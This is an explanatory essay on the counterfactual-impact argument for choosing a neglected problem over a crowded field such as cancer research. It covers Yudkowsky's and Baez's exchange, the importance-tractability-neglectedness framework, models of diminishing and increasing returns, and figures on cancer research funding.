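# The counterfactual-impact argument for working on a neglected grand challenge

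## What does the argument say, and why is it compared with cancer research?

Proponents of the counterfactual-impact argument hold that a capable person who wants to do a great deal of good should choose a very large problem that few others are working on, because one more person makes more difference there than in a large, well-funded effort. Writers on the long-term future of humanity made this case in the 2000s, mostly to draw people to work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, but the same reasoning can also apply to other problems. The argument has since become common career advice in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

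Suppose a biologist finishing her doctorate has two job offers. One is from a cancer institute, in a field with many thousands of researchers and billions of dollars in funding. The other is from a small group studying a danger that could kill a large part of humanity and that only a few hundred people in the world work on. Both problems are worth solving, and it is hard to say which is worse. Proponents of the argument think she should decide by how much difference her joining each effort would make.

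Written out, the reasoning has five premises:

1. The problem is vast. Solving it would matter to a large part of humanity, perhaps to everyone who will ever live.
2. Few people work on it.
3. Added effort helps: more work makes a solution likelier, or brings it sooner.
4. This person can do the work well.
5. If this person does not do the work, nobody else will do it in time.

From these the proponent concludes that she will probably do more good on the neglected problem than in the crowded field. Because this conclusion compares the two fields, it also requires that one more good biologist in cancer research adds little, or takes a place that another good biologist would have filled.

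The second premise matters less than its prominence suggests, because working on a problem with few others has no merit in itself. A shortage of people suggests that useful work remains undone, which supports the third premise, and that nobody else is about to do it, which supports the fifth. But a problem may also be short of people because nobody has found anything useful to do about it.

The usual objection is that someone else would do the work anyway. An objector can grant that the problem is vast, that few people work on it, that effort helps and that the biologist is good at it, but still deny the fifth premise. Proponents rely on the same thought when they argue against the crowded field. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, a guide from a careers organisation within effective altruism, argues for preferring neglected issues because in a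 crowded area somebody else would probably have done the same thing soon afterwards. The two sides therefore share a principle but disagree about a matter of fact, namely how readily other people would fill the gap in a small field compared with a large one.

### Average, marginal and counterfactual impact

Average, marginal and counterfactual impact are easy to confuse. If 100 researchers in a field solve 50 problems a year between them, their average impact is half a problem each. If a 101st researcher joins and the yearly total rises only to 50.2, because the others had already taken the easier problems, her marginal impact is 0.2 of a problem. Her counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if she acts and what would have happened if she had not. Suppose she took a funded post that the runner-up would otherwise have accepted, bringing the total to 50.15. Her counterfactual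 impact on the field is then 0.05 of a problem a year, a tenth of the average. If the post would have stayed empty without her, her counterfactual impact is the full 0.2.

The argument depends on the other two figures, not the average. A person who says "cancer research has saved millions of lives, so I should join it" is reasoning from the average.

Average and marginal effects differ in persuasion as well as research. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a post about getting AI researchers to take safety seriously, notes that some researchers had needed only a few blog posts and were already on board. Others would hold out until they had been friends for years with someone who cared about the subject. A large group in between might be won over by good technical papers, but nobody had yet written them. The effort it took to persuade the first researchers is therefore a poor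 guide to how much the next ones will need.

Counterfactual impact can even be negative. 80,000 Hours give the example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside and performs CPR himself. The patient survives, but with a permanent spinal injury that the better-trained paramedics would not have caused. Another of their examples is less convincing. They argue that a fundraiser who brings in £1,000 has most likely only moved money from other charities, because total giving is a roughly constant share of national income. That share may well be constant, but fundraisers as a group may be keeping it from falling, in which case some of the £1,000 is new money. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the person had not acted, so estimates of counterfactual impact depend on assumptions about, for example, where the £1,000 would otherwise have gone.

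### Yudkowsky's versions

The best-known early statements of the argument come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who helped to found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Singularity" here means the point at which technology produces intelligence greater than human. The first people to organise around the idea thought it would happen whatever they did. Gordon Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an early primer for sympathisers, treats the event as inevitable and therefore emphasises making it safe. This view already includes a counterfactual assumption that someone will build the machine in any case, and that a volunteer can only hope to affect what kind of machine it is.

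In 2007 Yudkowsky wrote a five-minute talk for a small conference that put the case in its shortest form. He spent nearly all of it on the first premise. Human intelligence produced technology, and a technology that improves intelligence would feed back on itself, a process that the statistician I. J. Good had named the "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Since possible minds vary enormously, the outcome depends on which kind goes through the process first. Yudkowsky concluded that this was probably the most important issue in the world. He covered the next two premises in two sentences, writing that "Right now, almost no one is paying serious attention" and that the marginal impact of additional efforts "could be huge". He didn't say how many people were working on the problem or estimate the impact. He also didn't discuss whether his listeners were suited to the work or whether others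 would take it up without them, and only invited them to come and talk to him.

Eliezer Yudkowsky once made the fifth premise about himself. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* quotes him on what would happen if a meteorite hit him: a colleague would have the task of recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one showed up, and he knew of nobody at the time who could take over the project. The critic objected that readers could easily take this as a claim that his work was worth more to humanity than almost anyone else's, and would then avoid the whole subject. This objection concerns publicity and leaves open whether he was right. But the example does show how rare a person must believe their own abilities are to accept the fifth premise about themselves.

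Yudkowsky gave a much fuller version of the argument to John Baez, a mathematical physicist who was wondering what to do with the rest of his career. Baez published the exchange as *This Week's Finds (Week 313)* (2011). Baez believed that the world was in the middle of a mass extinction and wanted to do something about it, even something small. He asked whether powerful AI might arrive too late to help, in which case he should perhaps work on short-term solutions. Yudkowsky said that he planned around a rough guess of 2030, but that his decisions did not depend on that date.

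Yudkowsky's answer began with an experiment in which researchers asked three groups of people how much extra tax they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people offered only ten per cent more to save a hundred times as many birds. Yudkowsky took this to show that people give until they feel a "warm glow", which has almost nothing to do with how much good the money does. If that feeling guides both where people give and what they work on, a vast problem can remain neglected. This helps reconcile premises one and two, since one would otherwise expect a vast problem to have attracted many people already.

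The remedy, he said, was to think consciously about scope and marginal impact. Saving species from extinction was a prestigious cause that might already have a hundred thousand researchers and billions of dollars a year, so one had to ask what another person would add. On scope, he asked Baez to compare a future in which 95 per cent of the non-primate species now alive survive this century with one in which 80 per cent do. He thought that difference was small compared with the difference between a future with intelligent life and one without it. He added a third factor, comparative advantage, which is the economist's term for the work a person gives up least to do. He gave the example of a lawyer who spends an hour serving in a soup kitchen when she could have worked that hour as a lawyer and donated the fee. He told Baez, "I think I'll go ahead and say 'not environmentalism'," because he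 thought the product of scope, marginal impact and Baez's comparative advantage could not be highest there.

Multiplying scope, marginal impact and comparative advantage makes sense if scope is the value of solving the whole problem, marginal impact is the fraction of the problem that a typical extra worker removes, and comparative advantage adjusts for the particular person. If "marginal impact" instead means the total good that one more person does, it already includes scope, and multiplying by scope counts it twice. On the first reading, a factor near zero makes the product small however large the others are. Yudkowsky accepted this when he said that most people cannot work effectively on AI. He gave no numbers for any of the three factors.

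Two things he told Baez are also in tension. He said that if ten people worked on environmentalism and millions on "Friendly AI", his name for AI with goals that are good for humanity, he could perhaps see the next dollar going to environmentalism. On that reasoning, the choice depends on how many people already work in each field. But he also said that even a large chance of saving the extra species was nearly impossible to weigh against a tiny chance of saving the whole future. On that view, the stakes are so unequal that the number of people in either field hardly matters. A reader can accept the argument from crowding without accepting the second claim, which depends on how one treats very small probabilities of very large gains.

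The poster who opened the LessWrong thread *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)* raised a different difficulty, that ordinary events affect extraordinary ones, so anything global warming does to human society has some influence on the risk of extinction. Yudkowsky had partly answered this in the interview by saying that a short-term problem might bear on existential risk, but never perfectly, so one should discount it, probably by a lot. He did not say how large the discount should be, though the strength of the objection depends on it.

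### What Baez did

In the interview, Baez replied "Ably argued!" and promised to post any interesting answer he thought of later. Some LessWrong readers assumed he would return to his previous work. He told them in the same thread that he had given up his old research, n-category theory and quantum gravity, the summer before, and that talking to Yudkowsky in the autumn of 2010 had helped him decide against "environmentalism" in the customary sense. He thought it only made sense to do something new, and that it ought to involve mathematics because he had spent forty years getting good at it.

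Baez followed the advice about crowding and comparative advantage but not the advice about AI. It is hard to say how much Yudkowsky influenced this choice. Baez had been asking much the same question since at least *Science and the Environment* (2008), where he wondered whether a mathematical physicist could do anything for the planet that a biologist or a politician couldn't do better. In the summer of 2010, before the conversation, he was already using a new blog to get scientists talking about such problems (Baez 2010, *Azimuth*).

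In April 2011 a reader asked him about the millions of bright people already working on the environment. He answered, in a reply that a LessWrong member excerpted in *What To Do*, that he would happily leave these problems to others if so many people weren't already doing the same. His Azimuth Project might fail badly, he wrote, but it was at least an attempt at something new. Its most visible part was network theory, a step towards the mathematics he thought people would need to understand complex systems. He added that he was not satisfied and that working out the best way to help was very tricky.

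A year later, Baez was firmer about AI. In March 2012 he told the charity evaluator GiveWell that he was not persuaded by the argument that AI risk deserved more money because it received so little and the stakes were so large, according to GiveWell's *Notes from conversation with John Baez* (2012). He expected AI safety to matter in the future, but he thought climate change and resource shortage were more pressing and had seen no sign that strong AI was near. He also did not think that maximising expected utility was the right framework for such choices. At the time, he was trying to recast applied problems in language that would attract pure mathematicians, and writing interactive explanations of climate models, to bring more brainpower to real-world problems. Recruitment was hard. Baez later wrote that mathematicians were often sympathetic to Azimuth but felt unable to handle the problems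 involved.

He suggested to GiveWell that the most neglected research on climate and energy might be in the areas that environmentalists find impure: capturing and burying carbon dioxide, nuclear power, and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). If he was right, a newcomer can't learn much about how crowded a particular area is from the total number of people who work on "the environment". The same is true of cancer research, where only a handful of specialists may study a rare tumour.

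### Where cancer research comes in

Cancer research is a useful comparison for the argument because nobody doubts its worth. If a neglected problem were compared with a trivial job, it would be unclear whether the conclusion depended on the problem's importance or on how few people work on it. When the comparison is with cancer research, much more of the difference has to come from how many people already work on each problem.

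The early texts do not use cancer research as their example of a crowded field. Worley hoped that his primer would reach someone who would help to write the AI "rather than die a starving artist in some gutter". *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) lists a cancer patient among the suffering people whom Yudkowsky could look in the eye because he was working to end their troubles. He mentions cancer research once in the 2011 interview, joking that if a dollar could save a billion puppies, he wouldn't scream at someone who spent it on that instead of cancer research. In that interview, cancer research is an example of a worthy use of money, and species conservation is the example of a crowded field.

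Effective altruists made the comparison with cancer research explicit in later discussions. In the forum thread *Is AI safety still neglected*, one contributor answered that AI safety was much less neglected than it had been, but still neglected compared with cancer research or climate change. *The case against "EA cause areas"* questions the habit of thinking in cause areas, using the example of a cancer researcher who knows in the abstract that her personal fit should count but still feels that her career is somehow wrong for an effective altruist. It points out that although humanity as a whole may neglect pandemic preparedness, effective altruists very likely put fewer of their own resources into cancer research than into preparedness. Which count she should use depends on what she would contribute. If she would do the same experiments as any other good oncologist, the worldwide figure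 is the right one and the field is crowded. If she would bring something the field lacks (the example given is the habit of measuring impact and deciding by it), few people may be able to do the same, even in a field of many thousands.

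## Why should one more person count for more in a small field?

The number of people in a field matters to a newcomer only if each of them leaves less useful work for the next. Proponents think this usually happens, because people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of mass immunisation of children. It is extremely effective, but governments and several large foundations already pursue it, so it is unlikely to be a new donor's best opportunity. An older 80,000 Hours post, *The Road Less Travelled*, gives the opposite example of neglected tropical diseases, which rarely affect westerners and tend not to kill, so for a long time few people paid attention to them. Drug companies were giving the treatments away, and all that remained was to distribute them, at about 50p per person per year.

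A simple model puts numbers on this. Let N be the number of people in a field, and suppose that

progress = k ln(N)

where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount every time N doubles, and k is a constant for the field. One more person adds k ln(N + 1) − k ln(N), which in any sizeable field is very close to k/N. In a field of 1,000 people the newcomer adds about 0.001k, and in a field of 100,000 she adds about 0.00001k. If k is the same in both, she adds about 100 times more in the smaller one. Doubling either field would produce the same progress, about 0.69k, but that takes 1,000 recruits in the small field and 100,000 in the large one.

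### What k contains

Two fields rarely have the same k. To see what goes into it, it helps to look at how 80,000 Hours break down the good that one more person does. They use three factors, in a framework that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving first created:

- scale = good done ÷ per cent of the problem solved
- solvability = per cent of the problem solved ÷ per cent increase in resources
- neglectedness = per cent increase in resources ÷ extra person (or dollar)

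Multiplying the three factors cancels "per cent of the problem solved" and "per cent increase in resources", leaving the good done per extra person. Suppose that solving one per cent of a problem saves 10,000 years of healthy life, that one per cent more effort solves 0.1 per cent of the problem, and that 1,000 people work on it, so one more person raises the effort by 0.1 per cent. That person then saves 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 100 years of healthy life. If 100,000 people worked on the problem and the first two factors stayed the same, one more person would save one year.

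In the logarithmic model, neglectedness is the 1/N factor, and k is scale multiplied by solvability. A small N therefore doesn't by itself show that one more person would add much, because k may be small too. 80,000 Hours make the same point with ageing, which they say causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Very few institutes work directly on its causes, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard to solve.

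In 80,000 Hours' scoring system, other factors can easily outweigh neglectedness. Every two points represent a factor of ten. A problem that receives $100 million a year gets four more points for neglectedness than one that receives $10 billion, a hundredfold advantage. But it loses those four points if doubling the effort would solve only 0.1 per cent of it, compared with 10 per cent of the better-funded problem. The scores for scale cover an even wider range. 80,000 Hours say their totals sometimes make working on one problem look 10,000 times more effective than working on another, but they don't believe the real differences are that large.

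Solvability may vary less than their table allows. The forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* starts from a typical problem on which doubling the effort gives a 10 per cent chance of success. A problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the present resources, to reach the same 10 per cent, and most solvable problems are easier than that. A problem ten times easier would be solved by a single doubling, and few important problems that easy remain unsolved. Most problems therefore differ in solvability by a factor of no more than about 100. The estimate excludes problems that nobody knows how to attack, such as teleportation. Even within this narrower range, a difference in solvability could be just large enough to cancel a hundredfold difference in crowding.

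We also have reason to expect k and N to rise together. A society that allocated its researchers to maximize total progress would move them between fields until k/N was the same in all of them. If cancer research then had 100 times as many people as another field, its k would be 100 times as large, and the biologist with two job offers would add the same amount in either. She would add more in the smaller field only if it had fewer researchers relative to its k than cancer research did.

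A field can stay too small because the newcomer and the rest of society value different things. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* argues that if a person cares about some outcome K times more than society does, she should expect about K times the usual return from working on it. Society invests in each outcome until the next unit is only just worth its cost, so that unit is worth ten times its cost to someone who values the outcome ten times as highly. The argument covers opportunities that society almost takes up. An opportunity that nobody has seriously considered may be excellent or worthless. A field can also stay too small because people share the newcomer's values but do not notice how big the problem is, as Yudkowsky's point about the drowning birds suggests. Someone who thinks society has weighed the two problems about right has no reason to accept the hundredfold figure, however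 few people work in the smaller field.

### How much money goes into cancer research

The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) describes itself as the world's largest funder of cancer research. Its budget for fiscal year 2025 was about $7.2 billion (*FY2026 NCI Congressional Justification*). In the same document, the administration asked to cut that by 37 per cent, but Congress raised it to $7.35 billion for 2026 (*NCI Budget and Appropriations*).

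World figures are less certain. Du, Brede and colleagues (2025), in *Public and philanthropic research funding, publications and research networks for cancer*, counted 107,955 awards worth $51.4 billion between 2016 and 2023. Yearly funding fell throughout that period, except for a rise in 2021, and was $6.1 billion in 2023. That is less than the National Cancer Institute's budget alone, so the count must be incomplete. It leaves out private companies and includes only $21.9 billion over the eight years from the National Institutes of Health, the institute's parent agency. Awards from outside the United States averaged about $2.75 billion a year. Adding that to the institute's full budget gives roughly $10 billion a year, excluding spending by drug companies.

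| Field | Funding per year | What another $1 million adds |
|---|---|---|
| World cancer research in 2023, as Du and colleagues count it | $6.1 billion | 0.016% |
| US National Cancer Institute, 2025 | $7.2 billion | 0.014% |
| The institute's budget plus awards from other countries | about $10 billion | 0.01% |
| A field that receives $100 million | $100 million | 1% |

If k is the same in both fields, $1 million would do 60 to 100 times more in the small field, and company money would widen the gap.

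But cancer research also contains small fields. Du and colleagues found $888 million for research on cancer surgery over the eight years, or about $111 million a year, although more than 80 per cent of patients need surgery at some point. Another $1 million would raise the annual figure by 0.9 per cent, nearly as much as in the $100 million field. The real total is probably higher, since Du and colleagues warn that missing private money may affect the surgery figure in particular. Still, a young oncologist persuaded by the argument from crowding might do better to move into surgical research than to leave cancer research.

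She could take this too far by choosing too narrow a field. Testicular cancer received about $3.5 million a year in the same count, so $1 million would add 28 per cent. But curing it would help far fewer people than curing cancer, so k shrinks along with N. Its researchers also draw on work counted elsewhere, such as research funded by the $16.5 billion for cancer in general. 80,000 Hours warn that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that anyone who wants to can make a problem look more pressing by redefining it. Surgery is a better example because it is a small field that matters to most patients.

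### What cancer research has bought

A cancer researcher might reply that her field's funding has produced results. The best estimates of these results are for the large clinical trials that the National Cancer Institute funds. Unger, Nghiem and colleagues (2019), in *Association of National Cancer Institute–Sponsored Clinical Trial Network Group Studies*, looked at 182 such trials and found that 82 had influenced treatment guidelines or the approved uses of drugs. Each of those 82 had cost the federal government about $16.6 million.

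A later paper from Unger's group, *Population, Clinical, and Scientific Impact of National Cancer Institute's National Clinical Trials* (2022), estimated how much life the trials had added. Of 544 trials, 162 showed a statistically significant benefit on at least one outcome. Where the new treatment had lengthened survival, the researchers used cancer registries and life tables to apply the benefit measured in the trial to the American patients who could have received the treatment. By the end of 2020, these treatments had added an estimated 14.2 million years of life (95 per cent confidence interval 11.5 to 16.5 million). The federal cost was $326 per year of life added.

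The $326 figure is remarkably low, partly because it leaves out most of the laboratory research that led to the treatments. Multiplied by 14.2 million, it comes to about $4.6 billion, which is less than the National Cancer Institute now spends in a single year, so it can only be the cost of running the trials. The estimate also assumes that doctors across the country gave the treatments and that their patients did as well as the volunteers in the trials.

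Even if the figure of $326 per year of life is exactly right, it is an average, and a donor with another $1 million needs to know what the next trial would add. If returns follow the logarithmic model, the average contribution in a field of N people is k ln(N)/N and the marginal one is k/N, so the average is ln(N) times larger. That is about 7 times in a field of 1,000 people and 11.5 times in a field of 100,000, counting progress from the first researcher. If the ratio for trials were 11.5, the next year of life would cost about $3,700. That would still be cheap by the standards of American medicine, so a high average is some evidence that the next dollar does good, though not of how much.

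Nobody has measured the true gap for cancer trials, and there are arguments for both a larger and a smaller one. If laboratories produce only a few promising treatments a year, existing trials are probably already testing them, and an extra trial would test a weaker candidate. But Du and colleagues found that clinical trials received only 7.3 per cent of the funding, while laboratory research received 76 per cent. They suggest moving funds towards the later stages, where patients would benefit sooner. If they are right, an extra dollar for trials may do much more good than an extra dollar for cancer research in general.

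Proponents of the argument can accept all these results. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site for the movement, points out that a field can deserve the most money overall and still not be where the next person should go. But a new, small field seldom has a record like that of the cancer trials, which is awkward for proponents. The biologist would be comparing a measured average in one field with a guess about what one more person would add in the other.

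### How good is the case for logarithmic returns?

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the main theoretical case in a series of posts. He began with a single problem. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* assumes that the problem is solved all at once when total effort reaches some threshold, and that nobody knows even roughly where that threshold is. The threshold should then seem about as likely to fall between 1,000 and 10,000 units of effort as between 10,000 and 100,000, so every doubling of effort has the same chance of success.

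Suppose people have already put z units into the problem without solving it, and that the threshold lies somewhere below y. The chance that the next unit solves it is then

1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z))

If 1,000 years of work have failed and solving the problem takes less than 100,000 in total, the next year of work has about a 0.02 per cent chance of success, and the next thousand years have about a 15 per cent chance. If 100,000 years of work had already failed and the upper limit were 10 million, the chance for the next year would be 100 times smaller. The chance follows the k/N formula of the simple model, with N as past effort instead of the number of people.

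Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, multiplied this chance by the benefit of a solution and arrived at scale, neglectedness and solvability without setting out to. He also noticed that solvability, the hardest of the three to estimate, matters less than one might fear, because the upper limit y appears only inside a logarithm. His example is nuclear fusion, with research spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and an even chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. On these guesses, each extra dollar brings an expected $22 of benefit by making fusion arrive sooner. Raising the multiple from 100 to 10,000 only lowers this to about $11.

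This argument describes what someone who knows little about the problem should expect, and the post calls the assumption behind it "never exactly true". Someone who knows more should use that knowledge. For example, if a project includes a lot of routine work that has to be finished before anything else counts, early effort has no chance of completing the project, and the first doublings of effort are worth much less than the later ones.

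Cotton-Barratt gives a different argument for fields that contain many problems, as most do. He assumes that the problems' difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. There will then be about as many problems that need 10 to 100 units of work as problems that need 100 to 1,000. If researchers take the easiest first, the second batch gives about the same benefit as the first but takes ten times as much work. Each tenfold increase in total effort therefore produces about as much progress as the previous one, and the same is true of each doubling.

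The finding of logarithmic returns still holds under some changes in how researchers choose problems. In one spreadsheet model, researchers don't know how hard any problem is and work on all 100 at once, each 5 per cent harder than the one before. If returns were logarithmic, extra effort would be half as useful after 2,000 units of work as after 1,000. In the model, its usefulness fell by a factor of only 1.4. With 200 problems, which span a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the predicted 2.

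The evidence from real fields is thinner. If a field's resources grow by the same percentage every year and returns are logarithmic, it should make the same amount of progress every year. In *Part 4* of the series, Cotton-Barratt (2015) lists cases that fit. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries rises in a straight line while resources grow exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also risen roughly in a straight line, despite exponentially growing spending. But Cotton-Barratt concedes that the drug figures may have causes other than the easy discoveries running out. Counting approvals or discoveries also treats them all as equally valuable, and over a few decades a straight line is hard to tell from a gentle curve.

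In a study that Cotton-Barratt cites, Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the number of all its contributors. He found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in young ones. If progress rises with the square root of the number of contributors, each additional person still adds less than the one before, but the decline is much slower. A newcomer to a field of 1,000 would then add only 10 times as much as a newcomer to a field of 100,000, compared with 100 times as much under the logarithmic relation. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress. His own theory also does not hold at the very start of a field, and many of the problems that proponents recommend are now at that stage.

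## When does a small field give one person less to work with?

A researcher who joins a field at its start has no textbooks, few colleagues to correct her mistakes and often no journal that will publish her papers. Saulius Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, describes this problem in animal welfare. He had found causes that almost nobody was working on, such as baitfish and the rodents that people feed to pet snakes. At first he saw this neglect only as an advantage, but he later decided it was also a drawback. Whoever goes first has to build the knowledge from scratch, probably in a new organisation where everyone is a beginner, and has to persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of. A donor who prefers suicide hotlines, by contrast, can fund an organisation that already runs them.

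Some of what a new field needs may already exist in a related field. Animal advocates know how to lobby legislators, and Šimčikas thinks this skill would help with baitfish. Their campaigns against companies would not help, because those only work on companies whose customers care about animals.

Until this set-up work is done, each added person may achieve more than the one before, which economists call increasing returns. In a critique of the idea that neglected problems are the best ones to work on, Donny Feng gives two other causes: people get better at the work with practice, and some things, such as a technical standard, become more useful as more people adopt them.

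Money and people also make each other more useful. Suppose a field's effective effort is the square root of the product of its funding and its number of people. One more person then adds about half the square root of funding per person, so if funding quadruples while the staff stays the same, a newcomer adds twice as much as before. A field can therefore look crowded to a donor and still be short of people.

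### The best place to join may be the middle

A curve that starts flat, steepens and then flattens again is called S-shaped. Suppose that N people solve this share of a problem:

share solved = N² ÷ (N² + 300²)

| People already in the field | Share solved | What one more person adds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.023 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.18 |
| 175 | 25% | 0.22 |
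| 300 | 50% | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 92% | 0.015 |

On this curve, a newcomer adds the most in a field of about 175 people, roughly nine times as much as in a field of ten. But a newcomer still adds more in a field of ten than in a field of 1,000. Increasing returns at the start are therefore a reason to avoid the emptiest fields, but they don't by themselves justify preferring the most crowded ones.

That comparison assumes that both problems follow the same curve. Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, argues that the curves can differ in scale and shape, so the number of people or amount of money in a field has to be read against that field's curve to judge how much the next person would add. For example, suppose a larger problem needs 30,000 people before it is half solved, and solving it would do 100 times as much good as solving the smaller one. A field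 of 17,500 people is then at the steepest part of its curve, and the newcomer does about nine times as much good there as among the ten people on the smaller problem.

Solar power is Feng's main example of a crowded field that still deserves more investment. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplies only about 7 per cent of the world's electricity. Feng argues that each investment makes others more effective by lowering costs and building up related industries, such as grid storage and charging stations.

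Learning that lowers costs as production grows can at most cancel the disadvantage of a crowded field. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost of a panel by a fifth, 1 per cent more production cuts it by about 0.3 per cent. Once total production is ten times larger, the same number of extra panels cuts the cost by only about 0.03 per cent. If the market has also grown tenfold, that smaller saving applies to ten times as many panels, so the total saved is about the same.

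Politics has sharper thresholds. A campaign that needs 51 votes in a parliament and has 20 gains nothing from the 21st unless 30 more follow. Ten activists who each choose a different one of ten such campaigns may achieve nothing, though together they could have won one. If returns diminished from the start, the activists would do better to spread out and would have little need to coordinate. *Neglectedness is overrated* makes a related point about protest, where each additional person can make the demonstration more powerful and draw in others. That is plausible for an unnoticed movement, but less so for one already in the news every night.

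A threshold matters in this way only to someone who knows roughly where it is. Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem also has a threshold, but nobody knows where it is, so the expected value of extra work still falls as work accumulates.

Some problems, such as developing a vaccine, yield almost nothing until somebody solves them completely. Suppose that a vaccine takes 10,000 years of researchers' time and the world needs it within 30 years. Every one of those 10,000 years is equally necessary, so the early researchers do not achieve more than the later ones. A steady team of 334 people would finish in time. If the field has 100 people, one more raises the work done by the deadline from 3,000 years to 3,030, but there is still no vaccine unless another 233 people join. If the field already has 333 people, one more is enough to finish the vaccine in time.

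80,000 Hours uses expected value for such problems, counting a 10 per cent chance of solving the whole problem the same as certainly solving a tenth of it. This is reasonable when nobody knows how much work the vaccine needs, because each person then adds a little to the chance of success. It would mislead someone who had good evidence that the field needed hundreds more people.

### Why is the field small?

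Even if every field has diminishing returns from the first person onwards, the smaller field may not be the better choice. Diminishing returns describe what happens to one field as people join it, but the newcomer is comparing two different fields. The people already in them had reasons for choosing where to work, and some may have known things that she doesn't.

Suppose two problems look equally promising to her, but 100 people work on one and 1,000 on the other. Under the logarithmic model, if the fields reached those sizes by accident, she adds ten times as much in the smaller one. If everyone else shares her values and knows exactly how promising each problem is, the smaller field gives her no advantage, because k will be ten times as large in the bigger one. Between these extremes, if half of the tenfold gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, reflects what other people know, she adds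 about three times as much in the smaller field (the square root of ten). An empty field is a worse sign still, because well-informed people would leave it empty only if even the first person to join would add less there than elsewhere.

Comparing only fields that seem equally important and equally solvable does not help someone choosing a field, because her estimates leave out what other people know and she has not noticed.

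*Neglectedness is not enough* concludes that a shortage of people is a good sign only if its cause is unrelated to the problem's importance or difficulty. Several such causes are plausible. People tend to care less about foreigners, future generations and animals, and to avoid working on small, uncertain risks or projects that will probably fail. The post contrasts problems neglected for these reasons with forecasting, international conflict and the way institutions make decisions, all of which effective altruists have recommended as neglected. Political scientists and economists would win quick recognition for progress on any of these three, and governments would have their own reasons to use the results. The post therefore suggests that these problems are just very hard.

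This suspicion may be too strong. Universities reward political scientists for publishing papers, and a paper can be worth publishing without making war less likely. So a subject may have thousands of researchers and still leave the useful work undone. But the argument is right that someone who thinks a problem is neglected by mistake should be able to say what the mistake is.

The cause also affects how long the neglect will last and what a newcomer should do about it. According to the same post, people who overlook a danger through bad reasoning still have an interest in noticing it, and will work on it more as it becomes obvious. A few people who publicise it early may then do more good than a few who try to solve it themselves. Neglect is likely to last when people do not care about the victims, because they have no such interest.

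### Do increasing returns stop early?

80,000 Hours accept that returns can increase, but think that within a problem area this might happen only at a very small scale, if at all. They think it is more common inside individual organisations. Increasing returns also cannot last long when the good in question is large. Somebody may find a way to save a life for $100 in special circumstances, but if the cost never rose, a trillion dollars would save ten billion lives, which is more people than there are.

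This shows that the curve must flatten eventually, but a young field may be far from that point. Economists expect firms in a competitive market to have passed the stage of increasing returns, because a firm whose costs fall as it grows can undercut its rivals and take their customers until its costs stop falling. Research fields and charities have no equally reliable way to grow past that stage. A small institute that would be twice as efficient at three times the size must first find donors who recognize this, so some fields may stay too small for years. Such a field should appeal more to a donor who can pay for twenty researchers at once than to a researcher who can add only her own work.

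*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* defends the framework (importance, tractability and neglectedness) more formally. It says that many critics attack only the informal version, but it answers them as if they had attacked the formal one. In the formal version, set-up costs lower a problem's solvability because a given percentage increase in effort solves less of the problem. This is correct, but someone still has to estimate by how much. An assessor who gives a brand-new field an ordinary solvability score will overrate it. The formula also breaks down when nobody works on a problem, since any addition to zero is an infinite percentage increase. 80,000 Hours avoid this by assuming that at least $1 million is going to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

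Their better reply is that working on an untried problem yields information. Such a problem could easily turn out to be more solvable than people think. Suppose the chance of this is one in ten, and one person could find out in a year. She would then have a nine in ten chance of solving nothing but saving others the trouble of trying, and a one in ten chance of showing many people a promising problem to work on. Šimčikas agrees that the value of this information can outweigh the set-up costs, and calls his own argument a minor one.

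However, what she learns is worth little unless other people act on it, so the most valuable finding may sometimes come from a crowded field. If a large trial showed that a popular programme, such as mass deworming of children, did not work, donors could redirect a lot of money at once. Early results from new fields also need checking, because if donors try many new ideas and fund the ones that look best in their first study, some of those will have done well by luck.

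### A few exceptional minds or many ordinary ones?

Some problems may need a particular kind of researcher more than they need many researchers. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky compared building a mind with building a star. We know that a star is hard to build because someone would have to gather an enormous amount of hydrogen in one place. Building a mind also seemed hard, but he thought that might be only because nobody understood how to do it, and that nobody could tell how much work would remain once the confusion had cleared. He saw the task as finding bright enough researchers and leaving them alone, not trying to "throw warm bodies at the problem". He later wrote that science "scales ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. There were vastly more scientists between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, but in his judgement the later period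 had not brought more change.

*Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a 2013 LessWrong post, disagrees with both passages. It agrees that twice as many researchers rarely solve a problem twice as fast, but attributes most of the slowdown to problems getting harder. It also argues that people give individual geniuses too much credit, perhaps because one person was often responsible for a major achievement in a small prehistoric band. Building the atomic bomb took more than 100,000 people, though many people associate it with Einstein. Scientists now share Nobel Prizes far more often than they did a century ago, and single-author papers have almost disappeared from the sciences.

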